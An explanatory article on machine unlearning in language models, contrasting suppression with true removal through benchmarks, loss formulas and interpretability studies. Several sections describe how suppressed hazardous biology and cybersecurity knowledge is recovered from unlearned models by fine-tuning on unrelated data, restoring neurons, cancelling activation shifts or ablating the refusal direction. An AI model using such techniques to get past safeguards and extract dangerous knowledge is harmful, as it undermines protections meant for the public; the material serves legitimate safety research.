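# Suppression and genuine removal of knowledge in unlearned language models

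## What unlearning is meant to do and what it can leave behind

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove certain training data, knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. They note that most of the early work responded to privacy law, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Since then, developers and policymakers have also turned to unlearning to remove copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, counted 810 papers on unlearning on one preprint server by December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

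An unlearned model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the knowledge (removal) or may still hold it in a form that somebody could recover (suppression). The two can look identical to a user. Telling them apart requires some idea of where a model stores what it has learned, as well as a definition of "lost". Researchers disagree on that definition.

### Weights, activations and the missing row

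A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It does this with its weights, a very large set of numbers (about eight billion in a smallish model such as Llama 3.1 8B). Training sets these numbers. The training program feeds the model text, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, and the weights stay fixed once training ends. The finished model has no separate file of documents or table of facts, so everything it has learned is stored in its weights.

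Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. The model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, which reworks each word's list separately. A new question changes the activations but not the weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise divides a model's memory into a part stored in the parameters (another name for the weights) and a part that appears as activations during use.

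Much of the research suggests that models store facts in their MLP steps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such a step expands the list of numbers, filters out weak signals and compresses the result again, so that a strong signal for one thing can call up what the model has associated with it. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews studies that read or edited facts in MLPs and finds strong evidence that facts are stored there. If each fact had its own small place in one MLP, unlearning might only require finding that place and erasing it.

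Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) cast doubt on that hope in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They took 2,000 prompts that Llama 3.1 8B completes correctly and 2,000 for Qwen3 8B. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They then ran the model on the same sentence with Bill Gates's name in place of Merkel's, and copied activations from that run into chosen layers of the Merkel run, at the position of the name. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers. On average, the shortest route they found to the answer took about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, often with gaps between the layers. In roughly four cases out of five, a second route through deeper layers also gave the right answer.

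Hochman and colleagues reached the second route by intervening, and they do not know whether the model ever uses it in normal operation. They also did not try to delete anything. But the second route matters for unlearning even if the model does not normally use it, because a method that blocks the main route could leave the second one working.

A language model doesn't store a fact, such as a person's birthplace, in a separate location where it can be deleted without affecting other facts, as a row in a database can. The training steps that taught the model the birthplace also changed weights that serve other facts, and later steps changed those weights again. Bogen and colleagues conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single training example in a model's weights. Makovska (2026) points out in *Memory Undone* that deleting a record from storage does not undo its influence on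 a model that has already trained on it. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) compares training data to something one has eaten, which is hard to give back.

### The model that never had the data

Unlearning methods are usually judged by first splitting the training data into a forget set, whose effect on the model should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The standard for comparison is a model that went through the same training on the retain set alone. An unlearning method succeeds to the extent that the model it produces resembles that one.

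Developers usually cannot replace a large language model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites the scale of the training data and outside auditors' lack of access to proprietary datasets. Someone would also have to find all the data to leave out, and Liu mentions the labour of finding every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Almost all practical methods therefore adjust the existing model.

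A model never trained on the forget set, which is the yardstick for unlearning, may still answer questions about that set correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that a model generalises, so it can get an example right without having trained on it. The same fact can also appear in the retain set. In other cases, nobody knows how the model would answer. Liu asks how a language model should describe Joe Biden, if not as a politician, and there is no obvious answer. A correct answer therefore does not prove that an unlearned model differs from the yardstick, and a wrong answer is poor evidence that it matches.

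### Four things people want a model to lose

Some unlearning requests are meant to remove the influence of particular data, for example when a person withdraws consent or a publisher objects. The model should then become what it would have been without those documents, which can mean removing much more than their content. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning produced by another company's model. If this training made the model better at mathematics in general, removing its influence means making the model worse at mathematics again, not just stopping it from reproducing the copied solutions.

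An unlearning request can also target a fact, wherever the model learned it. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of Dorian, whom anonymous posts falsely accuse of fraud. The posts disappear from the web, but a language model has already trained on them and repeats the accusation when his name comes up. Dorian wants the model to stop linking him to fraud, and the developer wants it to keep describing him as an entrepreneur and a skilled gardener. Removing a fact also raises the question of which related facts must go. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A model can also infer facts that its training data never states. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a model trains on one sentence saying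 that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another saying that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model can work out where Carlos will be, but there is no sentence about Carlos in Philadelphia to delete.

Unlearning can also target an ability, such as helping with a chemical weapon. Someone has to decide whether that ability includes only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and no list of documents settles this. A developer can use examples of the unwanted behaviour as the forget set, but they are only a sample, and the loss of ability has to extend to cases the developer did not think of.

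Finally, people may care only about disclosure, in which case blocking the output may be enough. After complaints that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reproduced public code almost word for word, GitHub added a filter that blocks exact matches. According to Aslam and colleagues, the underlying model kept the patterns it had learned from that code.

These four do not always occur together. Bogen and colleagues observe that if a developer removes every document containing a certain phone number and retrains from scratch, the model may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also show that the image generator CommonCanvas draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, although its training data held no unlicensed pictures of him, only things like personal photographs from Disney World. A filter, by contrast, stops the output but leaves the weights unchanged.

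### One word for several things

In a 2025 AI ethics conference paper, Aslam and colleagues argue that the terms "unlearning" and "forgetting" hide these differences because they can refer to any of three conditions. In the first, a system never learned something, or forgot it so exactly that it might as well never have learned it. In the second, it learned something and forgot it imperfectly, so the knowledge can resurface. In the third, it still has the knowledge but does not act on it, which they call suppression and do not regard as true forgetting.

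Yoon and colleagues support the distinction with an analogy. Suppose a state collects detailed records of where its citizens go and credibly promises never to use them. A citizen can still object to the state having the records. By the same reasoning, Dorian could object to a model that holds the accusation even if it never repeats it, so a perfect filter would not meet every legitimate demand. This seems right for privacy. The argument carries less weight where the worry is misuse, and they grant that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the goal is only to control what the model outputs.

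The same paper disputes the excuse that retraining is impossible. Stability AI removed explicit images from its training data and trained version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, from scratch, but it left in the work of artists who had asked for removal. The company could retrain when it chose to, which is a fair point against calling retraining infeasible in every case. But retraining one image model for a new release is weak evidence that a company could retrain a much larger language model each time a request arrives.

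Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for unlearning, and two 2026 proposals for fixing it conflict. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling that "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Researchers also classify methods differently. Aslam and colleagues put methods that adjust an existing model's weights under imperfect forgetting, whereas Bogen and colleagues count most such methods for generative models as suppression. The same procedure applied to the same model could therefore count as imperfect forgetting in one paper and as no forgetting at all in another.

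Part of the difficulty is the meaning of "know". Aslam and colleagues use the word in a deliberately minimal sense, in which a system knows something if it has encoded the information so that it can retrieve it or act on it "under appropriate conditions". Whether an unlearned model still knows something therefore depends largely on which conditions count. An ordinary question surely counts, but it is less clear whether a cleverly worded question or further training does.

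### Two benchmarks

Researchers mostly test unlearning methods on shared sets of questions, and two of these sets are especially common. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, covering details such as birthplace, birth year, parents' professions and books. They then trained existing models further on these profiles. The task is to make a model lose its knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 authors and keep the rest. Because the authors are fictional, the experimenters know exactly where the knowledge came from. Because the extra training is short, it is also practical to build a comparison model that never trained on the profiles to be forgotten. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. One small flaw is that GPT-4 was told to choose names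 that suited each author's birthplace, so a model that never trained on a profile might still guess the country.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests models for hazardous knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions stay close to dangerous knowledge but leave out the worst of it. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while the version in current use, as listed in *ICCU* (2026), has 3,668 (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry). Models pick up this knowledge during their original training from sources nobody has fully listed, so WMDP has no well-defined forget set and, in practice, no comparison model that was never trained on the material.

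Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, while a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the knowledge it has. They also argue that unlearning is better than training a model to refuse, because a user who gets past an unlearned model's safeguards still cannot get the knowledge from it. This is true only if the knowledge has actually been removed. A low score alone is not enough to establish that, so Yoon and colleagues treat WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability.

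### Four models and one birthplace

Suppose a developer trains a model on profiles of invented authors, much as in TOFU. One of them is the novelist Ines Halvorsen, born in Valparaíso. Her birthplace appears only in her profile in the training data, and the model learns it. The developer then wants to remove this fact from the model and uses her profile as the forget set. The developer might end up with any of four models.

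- **The refusing model** has had extra training to decline questions about Halvorsen.
- **The scrambled model** has had its weights adjusted so that its activations turn to noise whenever she comes up.
- **The hardened model** hides the fact, and its developer has also trained it so that further training does not easily bring the fact back.
- **The never-trained model** went through the original training without her profile.

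All four models score zero on a test that counts correct answers, but they respond to the question differently. The refusing model outputs a polite apology, and the scrambled model outputs a string of unrelated words. The hardened model names a wrong city. The never-trained model answers Bergen, based only on a Norwegian-looking surname.

The never-trained model lacks the fact and the refusing model seems to still have it, but the other two are harder to classify. The noise in the scrambled model might mean that the weights behind "Valparaíso" have changed beyond repair, or it might only mask them. A developer who fears misuse could say that the hardened model has effectively lost the fact if extracting it takes too much effort to be practical. Someone in Halvorsen's position could answer that the model still has it. The test can also give the wrong result for the never-trained model. If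 Halvorsen had been born in Bergen, that model would have given the right answer and been the only one of the four to fail, even though it is the only one that certainly never had the fact.

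## How suppression works and why it resembles refusal training

In the Halvorsen example, the scrambled and hardened models were hard to classify because a garbled or wrong answer is poor evidence of what the weights still hold. The training that produced the models is better evidence. The developer chooses a loss, a number computed from the model's outputs or activations, and further training changes the weights to reduce it. If masking Halvorsen's birthplace lowers the loss as much as erasing the birthplace would, nothing in the procedure favours erasing.

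### What the training rewards

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each word of a text. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the word, so it is about 0.1 if the model gives "Valparaíso" a probability of 90%, and about 14 if the probability is one in a million. Gradient ascent reverses this training on the forget set, raising the loss on "Valparaíso". Because the loss has no upper limit, making the word less likely always improves the objective, however unlikely the word already is. The objective also doesn't specify what the model should output instead.

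If it runs for long enough, gradient ascent ruins the model's other abilities too. Gradient difference adds a second term, the ordinary loss on the retain set, to hold them in place:

Loss = −Loss_forget + a × Loss_retain

The developer raises the number a to protect the rest of the model more strongly, but this protects only what the retain examples exercise. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) used a version of this method for comparison. It cut the language model Mistral 7B's accuracy on a set of fairly easy science questions from 81.3% to 35.2%. They had adapted the method to an unusual task, unlearning on request, so the damage may be smaller elsewhere.

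Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows this damage down. It compares the probability of a whole forget-set answer under the model in training (p_new) with its probability under the model at the start (p_old):

Loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

This loss approaches a floor of zero as p_new shrinks towards zero, and its gradient shrinks too. At the start, NPO's gradient is as large as gradient ascent's. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it falls to about 18% of gradient ascent's by the time the answer is ten billion times less likely than before. Training reaches that point sooner than the number suggests, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of all its words. The model stays coherent for longer than under gradient ascent, but a low loss still means only that one answer has become unlikely.

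Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, works on activations instead of answers. The developer picks one layer and a random list of numbers, u, as long as that layer's activations, and multiplies it by a constant c. With h for the activations at that layer, the objective is:

Loss = ‖h_new − c·u‖² on forget text + a × ‖h_new − h_old‖² on retain text

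The double bars stand for distance. The first term is small when any text on the hazardous topic drives the activations to the same meaningless point. The second is small when other text produces the same activations as before. On hazardous text, later layers then receive noise instead of the information they need, as in the scrambled model. *Unlearning Inspired By Representation Engineering* states the aim of RMU as lower accuracy on WMDP and unchanged scores on general benchmarks. Li and colleagues' version changes weights in only three neighbouring layers, so in a 32-layer model the other 29 layers, and any facts they store, stay unchanged.

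A developer can also train the model to give a different answer, such as "I don't know" or a false birthplace. In one such objective, from Takashiro and colleagues, the loss on questions about the unwanted fact is the negative log probability of the word "forgot", and the loss on other questions is the negative log probability of the correct answer. "Valparaíso" becomes less likely only because probabilities have to add up to 100% and "forgot" now has most of the total.

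The loss in these methods depends either on the model's outputs or, with RMU, on activations at a single layer. No term in the loss measures whether the weights still contain the fact.

### Adding a wrong answer

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that methods which inject incorrect or irrelevant information add knowledge when they should remove it. Suppose the developer trains the model to answer that Halvorsen was born in Oslo. The model learns the new answer but need not lose the original one, since a low loss requires only that "Oslo" be the most likely answer when someone asks where she was born. Another question, such as which ocean she grew up beside, may still draw on Valparaíso. Sun and colleagues call this obfuscation and report that it often leaves models vulnerable to probing questions.

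One possible reply is that adding a new fact can also remove an old one when the two share weights. Training the model to answer "Oslo" changes some of the weights that produced "Valparaíso", and enough training might overwrite the old answer. The objection is right that the training objective does not guarantee removal, but only an experiment can show whether the old fact survives in a particular model.

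Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model on automatically generated multiple-choice questions about a person until it gives every option the same probability. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. With four options, the loss is zero when each has a probability of 25%. Models trained this way refused to answer more than 90% of the time, and on probing questions they were about as uncertain as random guessing.

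This avoids planting a falsehood about Halvorsen, but it still rewards a flat pattern of outputs, whereas a model never trained on Halvorsen would lean towards Bergen. It is also a little awkward that a method proposed as genuine removal ends in refusals, because its outputs look just like those of refusal training.

Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to output "forgot" whenever the prompt marked the relevant fact as one to forget, then examined which answer was developing at each layer. The correct answer appeared in the middle layers and remained until the final layer, where "forgot" replaced it. In their words, the models "pretend to forget". The task made this result likely, because the models had to keep the fact to answer the same question normally under a different prompt. The same pattern would be a more serious flaw in a model meant to forget the fact permanently,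 since that model has no such need to keep it.

### Losing the sentence and keeping the name

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of every word in a forget-set answer, and most of those words carry no information about the person. In TOFU, one question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in" and repeats the details of the question before giving the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Many other answers follow the same template.

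Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, measured how much unlearning affects the template words compared with the names. They took models that knew all 200 TOFU authors, made them unlearn ten, and divided the average loss on the template words by the average loss on the names. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means the training was making the template words unlikely faster than the names. A model trained this way fails the test because it can no longer produce the words that lead up to the name.

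To check this, they trained the unlearned models further on harmless material to see whether the missing names would return. Questions about different people in the familiar form worked much better than other questions about the same ten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the material about the same authors restored no names, while the material in the familiar form restored them quickly. In a related experiment on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text in mock Latin brought back about as much as passages about Potter did. None of this material contained the missing answers, so the models must have kept them.

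As a repair, the same paper proposes having GPT-4o reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so that no single template dominates. With the reworded questions, the ratio settled near 1, meaning that the names lost probability as fast as the phrasing. After 50 unlearning steps, the same further training brought back no names. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Its answers to questions about the other authors scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original wording.

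TOFU is far more repetitive than most text a developer would want a model to forget, so the effect is probably weaker elsewhere. The repair's success also depends on counting a name as recovered only if the model outputs it in full. A model that produced "Basil Mahfouz" and stopped would count as having forgotten the name.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at the AI company Anthropic studied a wider range of methods. They examined publicly available models that had gone through unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The detailed figures come from a Chinese press account of the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

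The usual way to score a WMDP question is to see which of the letters A, B, C and D the model picks. Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25% this way, about what random guessing would give. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

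A model that knew nothing about cybersecurity would also rank some correct answers first, because the correct answer is sometimes the most natural-sounding of the four. WMDP doesn't include a model that was never trained on the material, so we can't measure how often that happens. Still, ranking the correct answer first on a majority of questions is well above the one in four expected by chance. The other nine models are harder to interpret, since a low ranking for the correct answer could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that unlearning disrupts the model more thoroughly.

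To find out how suppression works, Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons, the units that make up an MLP step. Each neuron computes a single number, multiplies its own fixed pattern by it, and adds the result to the running list of numbers for the word. Each model had about 460,000 neurons. 凤凰网 describes two ways in which unlearning interferes with this process.

In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the internal computation and worsens every answer that depends on it. The methods that look most successful on the usual letter scoring work this way. Shone and Dunlap liken the mechanism to a backdoor, a response that training has tied to one kind of input and that otherwise stays hidden.

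Other models appear to reach the correct answer about halfway through their layers, but the answer is suppressed shortly before the output. This happens with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), and TAR (a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning). The suppression comes from a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning makes them 3 to 50 times stronger, or several hundred times stronger under TAR.

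The researchers then tried to undo the suppression in several models by returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed correct answers moved back into first place. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), makes it less likely that the restored neurons themselves contained the facts, because it found facts spread over many neurons. According to 凤凰网, deleting a fact required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, so a few dozen neurons could hardly store the answers to a range of different questions.

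A second intervention avoids the objection because it only removes something. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations in a common direction by adding the same pattern of numbers on each cybersecurity question. The researchers cancelled only this shift in models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. The share of questions on which the models ranked the correct answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Subtracting the same pattern on every question can hardly supply the answer to any of them, so the answers were already in the models.

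For comparison, the researchers also interfered with the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, much as the never-trained model in the Halvorsen example falls back on Bergen. One might expect a plausible near miss like this when a fact is really out of reach. In most of the 23 unlearned models, by contrast, the original answer was still at the top of the ranking.

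A finding in the companion study may help explain why training so often masks knowledge instead of removing it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce the word "John" in answers to questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Disabling it to remove the hacking fact would also damage the biblical one, and the retain term in the loss penalises that damage if the retain set covers it. Masking the hacking fact with a trigger that responds only to cybersecurity text avoids this penalty. Where facts share neurons, masking may therefore be an easier way to reach a low loss.

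### What refusal training does

Refusal training makes no attempt to delete anything. The developer gathers requests that the model should decline, together with better and worse replies to each, and trains the model towards the better ones. A widely used objective for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO). If r stands for how much more or less likely a reply has become since the start of training (p_new / p_old), the objective is:

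Loss = −log σ(β × log r_preferred − β × log r_rejected)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as a polite refusal becomes more likely and a helpful reply to the harmful request becomes less likely. Removing the preferred reply from this formula leaves the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor. NPO therefore uses half of a standard objective for refusal training. Training on "I don't know" is just as close to refusal training, since it also rewards a set reply to certain questions. RMU differs from both methods because it does not score replies.

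Developers evaluate refusal training by counting how many harmful requests a model declines, and unlearning by counting how many questions on the unlearned topic it answers correctly. An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary findings, gives reason to doubt that the second count is a better measure of what a model knows.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Inside the model, features (patterns of activation with an identifiable meaning) for harm and for refusal combined to draw attention away from the correct option. When the researchers turned down a single refusal feature, accuracy rose back to 93%. Developers usually hope unlearning will produce a chance-level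 score, but here refusal alone produced one without removing any knowledge.

Other work also suggests that refusal is added on top of a model's existing abilities. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) traces most of the safety behaviour in several language models to about 5% of their neurons. Transferring the activations of these neurons alone could restore more than 90% of a model's safety performance without affecting its general ability. Many of the same neurons also matter for helpfulness, but at different levels of activity. In a model with 460,000 neurons, 5% would be about 23,000, far more than the few dozen that exposed suppressed knowledge in some unlearned models. The experiments are too different to read much into that gap, but in both cases changing a small part of the network determined whether the model displayed abilities it still had.

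### The argument that the two are the same

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues challenged Li and colleagues' claim that unlearning protects better than refusal. Yoon, Hong and colleagues cite Łucki and colleagues' paper as early evidence that unrelated text can bring back unlearned knowledge.

Łucki and colleagues measure hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP, the same measure Li and colleagues used to argue for RMU. They then attack unlearned models with the same general kinds of technique that defeat refusal training. None of these techniques teaches the model any biology or computer security, so they should fail if the knowledge is gone. But with RMU, most of the hazardous ability came back after fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples. It also came back when they removed certain directions from the model's activations. Ten unrelated examples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of specialist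 questions, so the model must have kept them. Łucki and colleagues conclude that, from an attacker's point of view, unlearning and refusal training are not fundamentally different.

The inference that recovered knowledge was never removed is hard to fault, and later results support it. In research on an "off switch" for dual-use knowledge, Anthropic found that an unlearning technique applied after training "only suppressed the knowledge", which a small amount of fine-tuning restored. Knowledge can sometimes be recovered without changing the model. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which models seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests, but no longer did once the researchers reworded the questions and used strategic prompts.

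Unlearning and safety training can both be undone, but that doesn't show that they are the same. Yoon, Hong and colleagues report that after further training on harmless questions in the familiar form, models with only safety training revealed the names far more readily than unlearned models did. That difference matters for estimating how much effort an attacker needs. The two may also work differently. Łucki and colleagues show that the knowledge survives unlearning, but it could be hidden by the refusal mechanism or by another mechanism that is just as fragile.

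### A search for the refusal switch

A 2026 experiment tested the first of these possibilities. It built on an earlier discovery that refusal in language models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. Removing that direction makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally decline. If an unlearning method uses the same direction to suppress facts, removing it should bring the facts back too.

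The researcher took six public versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each unlearned on the biology part of WMDP with a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. Two of the versions used ILU, an addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and one, IDK-AP, used "I don't know" answers. The last column of the table gives the results of a separate test that removed the shift in activations that unlearning had produced on biology text.

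| Method | Result of the search for a refusal direction | Biology score after unlearning | Score after removing the biology shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Removing the direction reduced refusals only partly | 28.0% | 53.9% |
| RMU with ILU | Clean direction: refusals fell from 98% to 0% | 34.3% | 57.9% |
| NPO | Output too garbled to measure refusals | 26.6% | 56.4%, but text still incoherent |
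| NPO with ILU | Output too garbled to measure refusals | 27.2% | No confirmed recovery |
| Gradient difference | Refusals fell, but output too garbled to interpret | 26.4% | No confirmed recovery |
| IDK-AP | No refusals left to remove | 34.9% | 42.1% |

Only RMU with ILU allowed a proper test, which showed that the model refused and hid biology knowledge through separate mechanisms. Removing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing altogether, but its biology score did not rise. The margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Removing the biology shift from the same model closed 61% of the gap to the original score.

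In most of the other models in the table, the experiment could not run properly because unlearning had damaged either the refusals or the ability to write at all, so the table does not provide five further cases against Łucki and colleagues. The original model declined 98% of harmful requests and the IDK-AP version declined none, yet the IDK-AP version's biology score was still less than half the original's. Ordinary refusal of harmful requests was therefore not what kept the score down. The cause could still be a related habit of claiming not to know, which a test based on harmful requests would not detect.

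The researcher also read the models' explanations for their answers, which few such studies do. Among questions whose answers changed after removal of the biology shift, the explanation supported the correct choice only 40% of the time for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In the rest, the model contradicted itself or wrote something irrelevant to its choice. But even on questions that these models had answered correctly all along, only about 60% of the explanations supported the answer, which suggests that the unlearning itself caused much of the confusion. The multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate how much usable knowledge returned, though by less than the 40% and 47% figures alone suggest. The samples were small.

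The result of Łucki and colleagues also held for RMU on a different base model. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on school mathematics raised its biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to its score before unlearning.

### How far the likeness goes

Refusal training and most current unlearning work similarly. Both make certain content unlikely in answers to ordinary questions but leave much of it in the weights, where a change that supplies no new facts can bring it back. This holds for most of the 23 cybersecurity models and several of the six biology models. It may not hold for the rest, and the rewording experiment on TOFU suggests that better training examples can make unlearning thorough enough that easy recovery methods fail.

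The mechanisms of suppression and refusal are loosely similar at most. A refusing model and a model with a cybersecurity trigger both respond to certain inputs by interfering with a computation that would otherwise produce the right answer. But NPO and gradient ascent work by inflating neurons that are active on all text, and the one clean test for a shared switch found two separate switches. How closely the mechanisms match therefore depends on the unlearning method, and it cannot be inferred from the training objective. NPO shares half its formula with DPO, yet it left a model too garbled to refuse anything.

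An unlearned model may retain the knowledge even if it keeps failing questions after its refusals are switched off. The model trained with RMU and ILU still scores about 34% on biology when its refusals are at zero, but removing a different direction raises the score to nearly 58%.

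## Indistinguishability from a model never trained on the data

A failed attempt to recover knowledge doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a better attempt might succeed. One definition of removal instead requires that nobody can tell the unlearned model from one that never trained on the forget set. If a model meets this standard, any test would give the same result on it as on a model that never had the data.

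### Exact unlearning

Ginart, Guan and colleagues defined this idea mathematically in *Making AI Forget You* (2019). The UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, had emailed one of them to report that some participants had withdrawn their data from research. The email left open what should happen to models already trained on those participants' records.

Training involves chance. A developer usually starts from random weights and feeds in the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two different models. There is therefore no single never-trained model to match. Ginart and colleagues compare probabilities instead. With D for the full training data and F for the forget set, exact unlearning requires that:

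distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D without F)

Indistinguishability requires the unlearning procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining on the retain set would. This is a property of the procedure, so a single unlearned model can't satisfy or violate it.

Retraining from scratch always satisfies the definition, so Ginart and colleagues treat exact unlearning as a problem of reducing computation. Some kinds of model need little. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by looking up the most similar stored examples, so deleting a stored example is enough. For k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups around central points, one of their methods rounds the central points to a grid. Removing one record then usually leaves the rounded points unchanged, and the method retrains only when they would change. Their two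 clustering methods were on average more than 100 times faster than the standard approach. Neither the nearest-neighbour nor the k-means approach works for an ordinary language model, although changes to the original training can reduce the computation needed for exact removal.

Exact unlearning doesn't protect the people whose data stay in the training set. Ginart and colleagues point out that even a procedure that publishes its whole dataset could support exact deletion.

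### Allowing a small difference

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the requirement, borrowing from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a result reveals about any one person's data. In their definition, the following must hold for every set of models T:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearning gives a model in T) / P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε

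When ε is zero, the two probabilities are equal and unlearning is exact. When ε is 0.1, an outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

A guessing game illustrates the meaning of ε. Someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to give an observer an unlearned model or a retrained one. The observer may examine the model in any way and then guesses which it is. Because the coin was fair, the odds in favour of either answer cannot exceed e^ε to 1 after the examination. The observer is therefore right with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73.1% for ε = 1, compared with 50% for blind guessing. At ε = 5 it is 99.3%, so a guarantee with an ε that large is very weak.

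A looser version, (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, adds a small allowance δ:

P(unlearning gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two procedures swapped. The allowance δ covers rare failures, which can be serious. With δ at 0.01, a procedure could leave Halvorsen's whole profile intact in one run in a hundred and still satisfy the definition, so δ has to be very small.

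Guo and colleagues also built a procedure that meets their definition for linear models. It estimates how much the removed example changed the weights and reverses that change. This is exact for ordinary least-squares regression, but for logistic regression it leaves a small error that could reveal the example, so they mask the error by adding random noise during the original training. The errors add up over successive removals, and if the noise stays the same, ε grows in proportion, so a procedure that starts at ε = 0.01 reaches ε = 1 after 100 removals. The proof also requires a training loss with a single lowest point. A language model's loss doesn't have one, so this proof gives no value of ε for methods like NPO and RMU.

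### Close in weights or close in behaviour

The distance between two models' weights is not a reliable measure of whether the models can be told apart. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a separate weight for each example, where a weight stays at zero unless its example was in the training data. If an unlearning method shrinks one of these weights from 3 to 0.001, the model is very close to one that was never trained on the example, but anyone who reads the weights can tell that the example was there. Their own method prevents this by adding noise, which produces small non-zero weights even for examples that were not in the training data.

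A large distance between two models' weights can also mislead, because reordering the neurons within an MLP layer changes many weights but leaves every output the same. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoid comparing weights because unlearning doesn't take the same path through training as retraining does.

Most tests of language models compare behaviour, which the general definition from Yoon and colleagues allows. The tester fixes a set of prompts and a rule for choosing words, then measures how far apart the models' answers are. The result depends on the prompts, so the hardened model in the Halvorsen example could match the never-trained model on every prompt tested and still answer differently on one the tester didn't think of.

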